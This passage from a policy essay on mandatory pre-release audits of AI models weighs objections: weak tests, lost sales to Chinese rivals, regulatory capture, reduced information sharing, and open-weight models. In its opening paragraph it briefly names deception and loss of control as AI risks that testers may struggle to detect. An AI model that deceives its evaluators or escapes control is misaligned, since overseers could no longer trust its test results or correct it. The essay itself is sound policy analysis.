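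Developers already rely on these imperfect tests when they decide whether to release a model, and they have a financial interest in the results. An audit law could also treat a first failure as a reason for more testing or a limited launch instead of a ban. These points answer most of the objection for hacking, where testers can see whether an attack works. They are less convincing for deception or loss of control, where an auditor may have no better evidence than the developer.

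Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that release limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. OpenAI's complaint about cyber defenders is similar, because a defender without the new model may face an attacker with something nearly as good.

A law can limit the delay by setting a deadline for the auditors, and it can let vetted defenders use the model in the meantime, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. It can also apply to every company selling in the country, including foreign ones, which would remove some of the rivals' advantage at home. American developers would still lose sales in countries that let competitors release sooner. Whether the audits justify those lost sales depends on how many dangerous releases they prevent or make safer, and nobody has an estimate of that.

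**Capture by incumbents.** Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, and they often help to write the rules. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics warns in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* that even voluntary review could become gatekeeping that favours incumbents. The White House's decision to invite only some firms to the August briefing supports his warning.

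A high threshold would exempt most small companies, and public funding could pay for audits of any that were still covered. Tillipman suggests publishing a common method and accrediting several outside assessors, so that no single body controls entry to the market. Auditors would also need to be independent of the developers they examine, as the experiment in Gujarat showed.

Politicians can capture an approval system too. Conner suggests that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor the president's family has invested in. The Atlantic Council article proposes that the Commerce Department restrict a model only after a written finding from its testing centre, and that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewal. Written findings would give courts something to review. But the centre has no permanent leader and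 a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, so it would need far more money and staff to do this job.

Enforcement can also make companies less open. The Atlantic Council article warns that they may stop sharing information with the testing centre if what they share could lead to a restriction. A mandatory audit reduces this problem because the auditor can demand the same records from everyone, but a developer could still skip tests whose results it would have to hand over.

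Moving abroad would do little to help a developer escape the audit if the law applied to any model offered to customers in the country, wherever the company had its headquarters. To avoid the audit, the developer would also have to give up those customers, and few would give up a market as large as the American one. A company could more easily leave a single state or a small country out of a launch. Such a law also would not cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

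The hardest objection to answer is that anyone can download an open model, one whose weights are public, even if it comes from a country with no audit law. The White House framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). One policy adviser told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

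A mandatory law need not copy that exemption. For a domestic developer, an audit is most useful just before it publishes the weights, because after that no one can stop the model from spreading. The law could also forbid cloud companies from hosting unaudited foreign models, which would make them harder for ordinary businesses to use but would not stop a determined person from downloading one and running it privately. Blocking a closed model protects very little if an open model can already do the same damage. If the closed model is more dangerous, the audit gives defenders time to prepare until someone publishes an equally dangerous open model.
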